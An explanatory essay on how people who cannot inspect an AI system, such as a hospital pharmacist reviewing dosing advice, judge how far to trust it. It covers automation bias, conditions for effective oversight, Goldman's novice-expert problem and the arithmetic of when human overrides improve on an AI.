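# How people without technical access calibrate their trust in the AI they oversee

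## Who oversees AI without being able to inspect it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person watch an AI system's outputs and accept, correct or stop them. Governments and companies rely on it as a safeguard in medicine, hiring, teaching and welfare, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The overseer is often a professional in the field where the system is used, not a computer scientist. Many overseers can see what the system produces but cannot examine its internals, training data, logs or test results, so they have to use the outputs and whatever other evidence they get to decide how far to trust it. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have studied how people do this, mostly in experiments where an AI gives advice on a single case, such as one scan or one prescription.

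In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist reviews doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious infections. Too little leaves the infection alive, and too much can damage the kidneys. An AI system licensed from an outside company reads the patient's record and proposes a dose, which the pharmacist accepts or overrides. *Nephrocast-V*, a real deep-learning model from 2025, predicts the vancomycin level in a critically ill adult's blood two days ahead, about as well as a clinical pharmacist using specialised dosing software.

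The pharmacist sees the proposed dose, perhaps a line or two of reasons (falling kidney function, the last measured level) and perhaps a confidence score. The pharmacist also has the patient's chart and years of practice. Real interfaces show similar information. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 licensed pharmacists checked whether the pills in a vial matched the prescription. The AI displayed a tick or a cross for each pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line, along with the model's estimated probability of being right. The pharmacist can't see the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its output), the patient records it learned from, the company's test results or the doses it got wrong at other hospitals. That makes its accuracy hard to judge. In *Beyond willingness*,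 a 2026 study of pharmacists' readiness to use AI decision support, their trust rested mainly on the system's accuracy and clinical relevance, and its "black box" character was a barrier.

### Three gaps

Calling this pharmacist a "non-expert" is imprecise, because the word covers three different gaps, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

A machine-learning researcher checking a summary of their own paper by a rival company's chatbot lacks only inspection access. The researcher knows the paper as well as anyone and understands how such systems work, but the rival's model is closed. A history teacher might have access but no technical expertise, meaning knowledge of how developers build and test AI systems and how such systems fail. If the school district owns an essay-grading program and hands over the code, training essays and error logs, the teacher can open every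 file but can't make use of them, despite grading better than the program does. An engineer who helped build a chess program has full access and technical expertise, but loses to the program every time. If asked to flag its bad moves, the engineer would mostly flag good ones.

Disclosure by the company would help the researcher, and a technically trained colleague would help the teacher. Neither would help the engineer much, because the system is better at the task than the engineer is.

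The pharmacist clearly has the first two gaps. Whether they have the third depends on the system, and if *Nephrocast-V* is a fair guide, pharmacist and system are already close in ability. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out the irony that developers often build these systems to outperform the human experts who end up supervising them.

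Some overseers understand AI but lack the pharmacist's domain expertise, which is skill in the subject the AI works on. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which a chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. A five-member board of AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the programme (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt, citing clinical concerns about side effects and drug interactions.

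### What the overseer actually does

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026), the report of a seminar at the German computer-science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, defines oversight as people monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. This definition covers jobs that require quite different things of a person.

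Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is set to move from review of each decision to monitoring. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) gives the schedule. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. In the first phase, often called having a human "in the loop", a mistake that the doctor catches never reaches the patient. By the last phase, doctors can no longer stop most individual mistakes, but they may notice patterns. As of July 2026, doctors still reviewed every order, and the company expected to move to full automation soon.

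Monitoring can reveal problems that no single case shows. If the dosing system ran slightly high for elderly patients, each dose might look defensible to the pharmacist, and only the average would reveal the problem. The Dagstuhl participants who worked on hiring software made the same distinction between reviewing individual matches and monitoring the algorithm's performance, since discrimination may appear only in the aggregate. But the developer often holds the aggregate data. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the same seminar, separates real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight of how the system behaves over weeks. Its usual example of a systemic overseer is someone on the development side. A pharmacist without inspection access can oversee single outputs but has little data for systemic oversight.

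Approving the actions of an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps by itself, is a different kind of oversight. A dosing agent might order a blood test, read the result, change the infusion and book the next check, pausing for the pharmacist's approval only before it changes the infusion. The pharmacist then judges an action before its consequences exist, perhaps from the agent's own summary of the steps so far. The seminar discussed a related arrangement for self-driving cars, in which one remote overseer is responsible for a fleet and each car alerts them in a critical situation. The overseer has to drop other work and understand a scene from a distance. They also depend on the car to detect that it needs help, which seems to me the weak point of any oversight by escalation. Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents,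 which might need guardrails fixed before deployment. Most experiments have people review single decisions, so applying their results to monitoring or to agents is an extrapolation.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Kim and colleagues define trust as the belief that an AI agent will support a person's goals under uncertainty. They measured this attitude by having pharmacists rate their trust from 0 to 100 after every prescription. Reliance is the overseer's action, in this case accepting or overriding the AI's dose. A pharmacist who doubts the system may still accept its dose because forty orders are waiting. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's real reliability, and researchers have several formal ways to measure that calibration.

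*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the pharmacist's situation. The researchers placed 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse and an AI screen. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, the AI recommended a dose of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors rated how far they agreed with each recommendation and said separately whether they would stop a machine that was about to give it automatically. The researchers asked both questions because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

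The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% counting the cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. Because safe doses were twice as common as unsafe ones, roughly four in ten of the doses they stopped were safe. The doctors therefore showed both overreliance (accepting wrong outputs) and underreliance (overriding right ones). The experiment probably overstates how well doctors catch errors, because the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made the unsafe ones extreme, and a dose that is wrong by a fifth would be harder to spot.

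One source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgment. Sterz and colleagues note that it is most likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational to spend attention elsewhere. This becomes a habit if nothing goes wrong for a while.

Automation bias also makes some reassuring statistics hard to interpret. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. The agreement rate could be high because the recommendations were good or because the doctors had got used to approving them. The sample was small, and the doctors worked with Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

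### The condition that is missing

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions an overseer must meet to be useful. The overseer needs causal power, a real ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, which a broken stop button does not provide. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job can take away. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

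The pharmacist can override the dose, is presumably awake, and wants the patient to recover, but may not meet the condition of epistemic access. Although the chart has plenty of information about the patient, the pharmacist has no direct way to find out whether the system does badly with patients like this one.

An overseer who cannot inspect the system may still qualify, because Sterz and colleagues ask only for enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of oversight and accept that an overseer may be ignorant of a good deal. They deliberately leave "enough" open because it varies with the setting, so a hospital cannot tell from the definition whether its pharmacist qualifies. Someone has to find out whether evidence from outside the system can make up for what the pharmacist cannot inspect. On their account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an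 overseer who could not have known about an error is not responsible for missing it. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes blame such people anyway.

The Dagstuhl report keeps all four conditions in its summary and in its account of the working group on definitions. A talk abstract by Langer and Sterz in the same volume lists three, apparently because its "control and power" condition covers both causal power and self-control. Every version includes epistemic access. The larger change is in who has to meet the conditions. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness for a single person, whereas Langer and colleagues allow oversight to be shared across several people and roles, so a colleague with inspection access might supply some of what the pharmacist lacks.

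Gaube and colleagues break the knowledge requirement down further. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. The three gaps match these conditions fairly well. An overseer without inspection access never receives much of the information. One without technical expertise may misread what they do receive, and one who is worse at the task than the AI may see a wrong dose without noticing the error.

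### Goldman's question

The problem is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) posed the modern version of the question, asking whether a novice can have good reason to trust one supposed expert over another while remaining a novice. He argued, against the philosopher John Hardwig, that a layperson's reliance on experts need not be blind. A novice who does not have the expert's reasons may still have reasons to think they are good. Goldman listed five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

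Unlike Goldman's novice, who has no usable opinions about the subject, the pharmacist knows vancomycin well and can compare the AI's dose with their own. Goldman treats judging another expert against one's own views as a separate problem. This method works as long as those views are reliable. Once the AI is clearly better at dosing than the pharmacist, a disagreement between them is more often the pharmacist's mistake, and the pharmacist moves closer to the novice's position. Goldman's five sources therefore matter more as the third gap widens.

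Judging experts by their arguments works poorly when the expert is an AI. Goldman calls many of an expert's statements esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check whether they are true. The novice can still watch a debate and see that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which Goldman counts as modest evidence of expertise. Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, since a well-coached witness can give them too. From a language model they are almost no evidence, because such models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. The dosing system also has no opponent to debate unless somebody sets one up.

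Agreement is where the difference between people and AI systems matters most, and Goldman's analysis is exact enough to show why. Suppose system X calls a dose safe. How far that should move the pharmacist depends on a ratio: how often X says "safe" when the dose is safe, divided by how often it says so when the dose is unsafe. Now a second system, Y, agrees. The pharmacist should multiply by a further ratio:

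P(Y says safe | X says safe, and the dose is safe) ÷ P(Y says safe | X says safe, but the dose is unsafe)

If Y agrees with X just as often when X is wrong as when X is right, this ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. Goldman's example is a guru with devoted followers. The number of followers is no evidence that the guru is right.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that X passes 90% of safe doses and 10% of unsafe ones, and that the pharmacist initially considers a dose equally likely to be safe or unsafe. X's approval raises the probability that the dose is safe to 90%. If Y is equally accurate and its errors are independent of X's, its approval raises the probability to about 99%. But if the two companies trained their systems on similar hospital records, Y might pass 60% of the unsafe doses that X passes and 90% of the safe ones. Y's approval would then raise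 the probability only to about 93%. Asking X the same question again may add no information.

Goldman requires only that a second opinion be independent enough that it would sometimes catch an error the first had missed. Dosing software that works from equations for how the body clears the drug is a better second opinion on a neural network than another neural network trained on the same data. But the pharmacist often cannot tell which kind they are getting, because that takes knowledge of the training data and some technical expertise to interpret it. Using Goldman's sources of evidence well can therefore require expertise that the novice lacks.

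Regulators and hospital purchasing committees may have seen test results that the pharmacist using an AI system never will, so their approval can give the pharmacist useful evidence about the system. That evidence is only as good as the inspection behind the approval. A pharmacist's licence rests on years of supervised training as well as exams, and people have a fair idea of what someone who passed those exams can do. A test score for an AI system supports much narrower conclusions, and it may describe a version that the company has since replaced.

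Interests matter when judging an AI, as they do when judging a human expert, but the company's interests matter as well as the machine's. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Vendors' accuracy figures, including Doctronic's, warrant the same caution as the company-sponsored studies.

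Goldman thinks track record may be the best source of evidence, and it also works well for AI. A novice who cannot check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made can check it on the day. Similarly, the pharmacist can compare the vancomycin system's predictions with the level the laboratory measures two days later. A system that handles hundreds of patients builds up a record faster than most human colleagues could. But the pharmacist sees only one hospital's share of that record, and an update can make the old results a poor guide to the new version. And when the pharmacist overrides a dose, nobody finds out what the AI's dose would have done.

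## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed research on how pilots, ship crews and plant operators come to trust machines. They treat trust as an attitude, as Kim and colleagues do, and add that the person must have something to lose if that trust is misplaced. Trustworthiness is how capable the system actually is. People can rely on a system more or less than its trustworthiness justifies. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept relying on a navigation system after it had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills relied too little on automation, rejecting controllers that could have helped them.

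Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Calibrated trust in the full sense also needs good resolution and specificity, which can be poor even when the overall level of trust is about right. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, so a pharmacist who trusts a 70% accurate dosing system almost as much as a 95% accurate one has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions of the system, or changes in its performance over time and between situations. A pharmacist with high specificity might trust a vancomycin dosing system for patients with stable kidneys and doubt it for patients on dialysis.

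People can misjudge how a system's accuracy changes over time. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants gave feedback to systems whose accuracy stayed constant. Those reviewing a system that detected objects in photographs thought it was getting less accurate, while those reviewing a system that sorted paragraphs by topic thought it was getting more accurate.

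Lee and See group the evidence for trust under performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Because the pharmacist can't inspect the system, they learn little about process and have to rely on performance. Lee and See warn that trust based on only one kind of evidence can be volatile.

### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

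It is easy to ask overseers how much they trust a system, but their answers are a weak guide to what they do. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science while they compared human-written and AI-generated explanations of electrical engineering, some of which were deliberately wrong. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, yet said they relied on AI more because it was available at two in the morning and nobody would think them stupid for asking. One student who knew that AI makes mistakes admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". The sample was tiny, and the students described their reliance in interviews instead of showing it in decisions. The study is evidence that people can rely more on a source they trust less, but it does not measure how often this happens.

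In a larger data set, from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire scores for relying on an AI system correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Questionnaires can even predict the opposite of what people do. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%.

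*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured reliance through behaviour and argues that trust scores cannot replace such measures. It also finds that researchers disagree about what to count, and sorts the studies into three competing views of appropriate reliance. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so their results may not apply to experts such as pharmacists or radiologists.

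### When review beats the AI alone

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and an overseer accepts or overrides each answer. The AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The overseer overrides a share *h* of its wrong answers (the catch rate) and a share *f* of its right answers (the false-override rate). Right answers that the overseer leaves alone make up *a*(1 − *f*) of all cases. Wrong answers that the overseer corrects make up (1 − *a*)*h*, because on a yes-or-no question overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one. Adding the two gives the team's accuracy:

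team accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

Review improves on the AI alone when this is greater than *a*, which happens when (1 − *a*)*h* is greater than *af*. Put differently, the overseer has to correct more errors than they introduce, so more than half of their overrides must be right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove the same condition in slightly different notation. Rearranged, it is a demand on the ratio of the two rates:

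*h* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The required ratio rises steeply as the AI improves, because right answers then so outnumber wrong ones that even a low false-override rate introduces many errors. The table shows the ratio, the highest tolerable false-override rate for an overseer who catches half of all errors, and the accuracy of a team whose overseer catches half the errors and overrides 10% of the right answers.

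| AI accuracy (*a*) | Required *h*/*f* | Highest *f* when *h* = 50% | Team accuracy when *h* = 50%, *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% | 82% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% | 86% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% | 88% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% | 89.6% |

An AI with 80% accuracy gets 80 of 100 cases right and 20 wrong. An overseer with the rates in the last column overrides 10 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, 18 in all. The team ends with 72 + 10 = 82 right answers, two more than the AI alone. If a different overseer overrode 18 of the 100 answers at random, on average 14.4 of those would be right and 3.6 wrong, and the team would end with 69.2 right answers.

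Average trust cannot measure how good oversight is. Both overseers accept 82% of the outputs of a system that is right 80% of the time, so by average acceptance both look almost perfectly calibrated. A questionnaire would give the same result if each reported a trust of 80 out of 100. But one overseer improves the system's accuracy, while the other lowers it by nearly 11 points. The 91% agreement rate from Utah's prescription pilot has the same weakness, because a doctor who rejected every eleventh recommendation without reading it would produce about the same figure.

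When the AI is 95% accurate, the selective overseer corrects 2.5 errors in every 100 cases but introduces 9.5, which lowers accuracy to 88%. An organisation that installs a better model, and whose reviewers keep working the same way, can therefore go from useful to harmful review without anyone noticing.

An overseer who overrides the AI whenever they disagree always submits their own answer, so the team is exactly as accurate as the overseer would be alone. If the AI is more accurate than the overseer, the team would be more accurate if the overseer accepted every AI answer. An overseer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on the AI's accuracy, but only by overriding selectively, when they have unusually good reason to think the AI is wrong.

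In experiments, reviewers' overrides have sometimes lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyzed data from an experiment by Liu and others in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. Participants who saw one kind of explanation caught about 13% of its errors and overrode about 15% of its right answers, so they were no better than chance at telling the two apart, and accuracy fell to 61.5%. In an earlier study by Schoeffer's group, participants without explanations caught about 50% of the AI's errors and overrode about 33% of its right answers, a ratio of 1.5. That ratio would be far too low to help with a strong system, but this AI was right only 57% of the time, so any ratio above 1.33 would improve accuracy, and participants raised it to 59.5%.

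In Festor and colleagues' simulation, intensive-care doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones, a ratio of about 2.9. Two-thirds of the doses were safe, so any ratio above 2 meant that they stopped more unsafe doses than safe ones. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, doctors with the same rates would have stopped more safe doses than unsafe ones. Overseers often catch a much smaller share of errors than these doctors did. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode 40% of wrong advice that came without an explanation. At that rate, an overseer of a 95% accurate system would override more right answers than wrong ones if they overrode more than about 2% of the right ones.

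In a small trial, a reviewer can easily appear to improve on an AI by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI gets seven of ten cases right and a reviewer overrides three at random, the pair has an 18% chance of beating the AI alone. If the AI gets 60 of 100 cases right and the reviewer overrides five at random, the chance is 31%. A hospital that tested its review process on a few dozen cases could therefore wrongly conclude that its reviewers know when to override the AI.

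With more than two possible answers, the overseer has to find the right replacement as well as the error. A pharmacist may see that a vancomycin dose is too high and then choose one that is too low. If *r* is the share of caught errors that the overseer replaces with the right answer, the condition becomes *hr*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*). At 80% accuracy, the selective overseer who finds the right replacement 60% of the time ends with 72 + 6 = 78 right answers, and no longer beats the AI. Counting only exact answers can understate the overseer's contribution, because a slightly low dose may be much better than a toxic one, and stopping a dangerous dose has value even if nobody yet knows the right one.

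The condition also treats each decision as separate. When an agent works through a series of actions, accepting one mistake can cause later ones, and stopping the agent in time can prevent several. The arithmetic can still describe approvals of single actions, but these experiments do not test whether it applies to a chain of them.

### What the common measures leave out

The simplest measures are the overreliance rate (1 − *h*) and the underreliance rate (*f*). Both are needed, because anyone can eliminate overreliance by rejecting every AI output. Even together, they don't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A radiologist who accepts a wrong reading may have been misled by it, or might have made the same mistake without the AI.

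Definitions of these terms vary. Schoeffer and colleagues call a person over-reliant if they accept a larger share of outputs than the AI gets right. By that definition, both overseers in the example over-rely slightly and equally, because each accepts 82% of outputs from an AI that is right 80% of the time.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) have people answer first, see the AI's advice and then answer again, to distinguish following the advice from happening to agree with it. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

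Their experiment had 200 online participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. People who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. For people who also saw which words had influenced the verdict, the figures were 39% and 69%. The rise in AI reliance was borderline statistically significant, and the fall in self-reliance was not significant. Average trust scores were almost the same in the two groups, 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so the difference in the behavioural measure did not show up in the questionnaire.

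These measures leave out every case in which the person and the AI agree at the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because nobody can tell whether the person was relying on the AI or on their own judgment. But in some of these cases both are wrong, and these may be the worst cases for a safety reviewer, since nothing prompts a second look. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's output also changes the situation. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many workplaces show the AI's output from the start.

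A high self-reliance score can also reflect stubbornness rather than vigilance. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten data sets with over 41,000 human decisions, including diagnoses of skin lesions and judgments of deepfakes. When the AI wrongly disagreed with them, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. But when the AI was right to disagree, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time and kept their own wrong answer the other 66%. They were therefore only 14 percentage points more likely to resist the AI when it was wrong. Because the AI was right in most of the disagreements, people would have been correct more often if they had followed it in all of them.

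Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, quantifies this difference. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs, where the wrong output is the signal and overriding is the response. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence of an error they require before they override. In the standard version, *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The selective overseer, with *h* = 0.50 and *f* = 0.10, has a *d′* of about 1.3. The random overseer has a *d′* of zero, and changing their criterion would not raise it.

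Two review processes can reach the same accuracy through different mixtures of sensitivity and bias. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that an AI recommendation changes how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient, and with it the kind of errors they make. An overseer with low sensitivity needs better evidence about individual cases, whereas one who requires too much or too little evidence may only need to learn how often the system is wrong and how serious each type of mistake is.

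The theory also implies that the selective overseer can barely improve a system that is already very accurate. Suppose they keep the same sensitivity, review a system that is right 95% of the time and set their criterion to make the team as accurate as possible. Under the standard assumptions (the evidence follows a bell curve with equal spread for right and wrong outputs), they should override only when the evidence of an error is very strong. They would then catch about 5% of the errors and raise accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the policy that maximises accuracy is close to accepting everything.

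However, a sensitivity score depends on which errors are tested, so a test of extreme mistakes, like Festor and colleagues', is a poor guide to how well an overseer spots subtle ones.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the one more likely to be right. It then calculates what the ideal decision-maker would score if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did when the two answers differed. The drop in score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between this constrained score and the participants' actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

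A simplified version can be applied to the 100 cases above. A perfect reviewer would override all 20 errors and score 100, or 98 if limited to 18 overrides. The selective overseer scores 82, losing 2 points for making the wrong number of overrides and 16 for choosing the wrong cases to override. The random overseer loses 2 and 28.8 points for the same reasons.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and others with law-school admission questions. Bansal's team had suspected overreliance when explanations failed to help, and participants did follow the AI somewhat too often. But the reliance loss was very small. Nearly all the shortfall came from failing to tell good advice from bad, so making participants more sceptical in general would hardly have helped. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better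 than people that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the human's answers, so the experiment was very unlikely to show a team beating its AI.

The method depends on what the ideal decision-maker could know. In the main analysis, Guo and colleagues estimate the ideal score from the same data they test it on, so it is an upper limit. Some of the discrimination loss may therefore be error that no reviewer could have avoided with the information on the screen. They repeated the analysis with a more conservative estimate and reached the same conclusions.

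### Two standards of success

Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the human and AI together are more accurate than either alone. This standard is useful for deciding whether to keep a human reviewer. If a hospital could legally let the dosing system run by itself, it would need some other reason to keep a pharmacist who makes the results less accurate.

A weaker standard requires only that the team do no worse than the unaided human. This is the natural comparison when a person has to make the decision anyway and someone is deciding whether to give them an AI. Suppose a pharmacist who is right 85% of the time alone reviews a 95% accurate system with the selective overseer's rates. The team reaches 88%, which passes the weaker standard because it is above the pharmacist's 85%, but fails the stricter one because it is below the system's 95%.

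Both standards, as stated, count every mistake equally, and in many jobs that is wrong. Accepting a toxic dose may cause kidney failure, while overriding a good dose may cost only a phone call and an extra blood test. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) makes the general point in signal-detection terms: the best criterion depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome. If accepting a wrong output is *K* times as costly as overriding a right one, review reduces the total cost when

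*h* / *f* > *a* / ((1 − *a*) × *K*)

At 95% accuracy, the selective overseer introduces 9.5 errors for every 2.5 they correct, which lowers accuracy to 88%. Their review still makes patients safer if *K* is above 3.8.

This fits Sterz and colleagues' view that the aim of oversight is to reduce risk. Similarly, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective when it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes by preventing or reducing harm. Neither view requires the team to be more accurate overall than the AI.

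People often can't agree on *K*. They may accept that a toxic dose is far worse than a needless check but be unable to say whether it is 20 times worse or 2,000. A safety floor is then the better standard. It counts only serious errors and requires that no more of them get through than if the person had worked without the AI.

The floor can be stricter than a comparison of overall accuracy. Suppose the pharmacist working alone would let through two dangerous doses in every thousand, and the AI proposes six. If the pharmacist catches half of those six, three reach patients. The team is still more accurate overall than the pharmacist alone, 88% to 85%, but it is less safe. To meet the floor, the pharmacist would have to catch at least four of the six, and more if their own overrides introduced new dangerous doses.

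A safety floor works less well when overriding the AI can also do serious harm. In sepsis, withholding a needed drug can kill the patient, so the hospital also has to count wrongly stopped doses as serious errors. The floor also becomes too easy to meet once the AI makes fewer serious errors than the person does. A reviewer who accepts everything will then meet it without catching any mistakes, so the hospital has to return to the stricter comparison, with costs included, to find out whether the review helps.

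## Learning how reliable a system is from outcomes and from one's own answers

People who cannot inspect an AI system can still learn how reliable it is by working with it. If they eventually learn the right answers, they can count how often the AI was wrong. Psychologists call this outcome feedback. The pharmacist gets this feedback when the laboratory measures a patient's vancomycin level two days after the system predicted it. In other jobs, the overseer never learns the right answer, or learns it too late for it to be useful. When a teacher accepts an AI's grade for an essay, nothing later will show whether the grade was correct. The teacher can only compare the AI's grades with the ones they would have given.

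### Counting errors

Suppose the pharmacist checks *n* of the system's predictions against the laboratory and finds no errors. If the system's true error rate is *e*, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the clean record rules out any error rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it leaves open is the solution to

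(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *e* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

After 60 clean cases, the error rate could still be as high as 5%. It takes 300 clean cases to rule out a rate above 1%, and 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%. A pharmacist who handles ten such doses a week would need six weeks to see 60 cases, seven months to see 300 and nearly six years to see 3,000. The vendor would probably have replaced the model long before those six years were up.

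The bound also describes only the average case. If six of the 60 patients were on dialysis, the pharmacist has six error-free cases for that group, and the error rate for dialysis patients could be as high as 39%. (For such small numbers the exact formula is better than 3/*n*, which would give 50%.) A record that justifies general trust in the system can be of little use for judging its reliability on the patients the pharmacist is most worried about.

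A few errors leave the estimate just as imprecise. Three errors in 60 cases are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 14%. Changes in the error rate are hard to spot for the same reason. If it doubled from 5% to 10%, the pharmacist would see an average of six errors in the next 60 cases instead of three. But a system that had not changed would also produce six or more about 8% of the time.

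Overrides also distort the record. If the pharmacist overrides every dose that looks wrong, the outcomes cover only doses that passed this check, so the system will look more reliable than it is.

Some AI agents produce outcomes even more slowly. If an agent works for a week before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, its overseer sees about 50 outcomes a year.

### Whether people learn from the outcomes they see

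The 3/*n* bound assumes that the overseer keeps a careful count. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors notice that an AI is wrong when they see the evidence one patient at a time. They recruited doctors through an online survey platform and asked them to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and half "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

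The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both, but the average ratings were 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

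The doctors' own choices made the AI's labels look accurate. The drug worked, and the doctors gave it more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive", so about 65% of those patients recovered overall, compared with about 48% of the others. To discover the mistake, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients in each group, 70% of whom recovered in both.

This explanation doesn't fit the second experiment, in which 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug. The 118 doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 for the two groups when the correct rating was zero. Vinas and colleagues point to a known illusion in which people infer that a treatment causes recovery because it is often given and patients often recover.

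Learning was harder in this task than it would be for the pharmacist. A recovery did not show whether the AI had labelled that patient correctly, whereas a blood test shows directly how far off a predicted level was. The doctors also had no charts or medical history. The researchers did not tell them whether anyone had validated the classification system, and think the doctors probably assumed someone had. But many real outcomes are also only indirect evidence of whether an AI was right. A caseworker who follows an AI's advice to leave a child with the family, and hears of no further trouble, doesn't learn whether the AI assessed the risk correctly.

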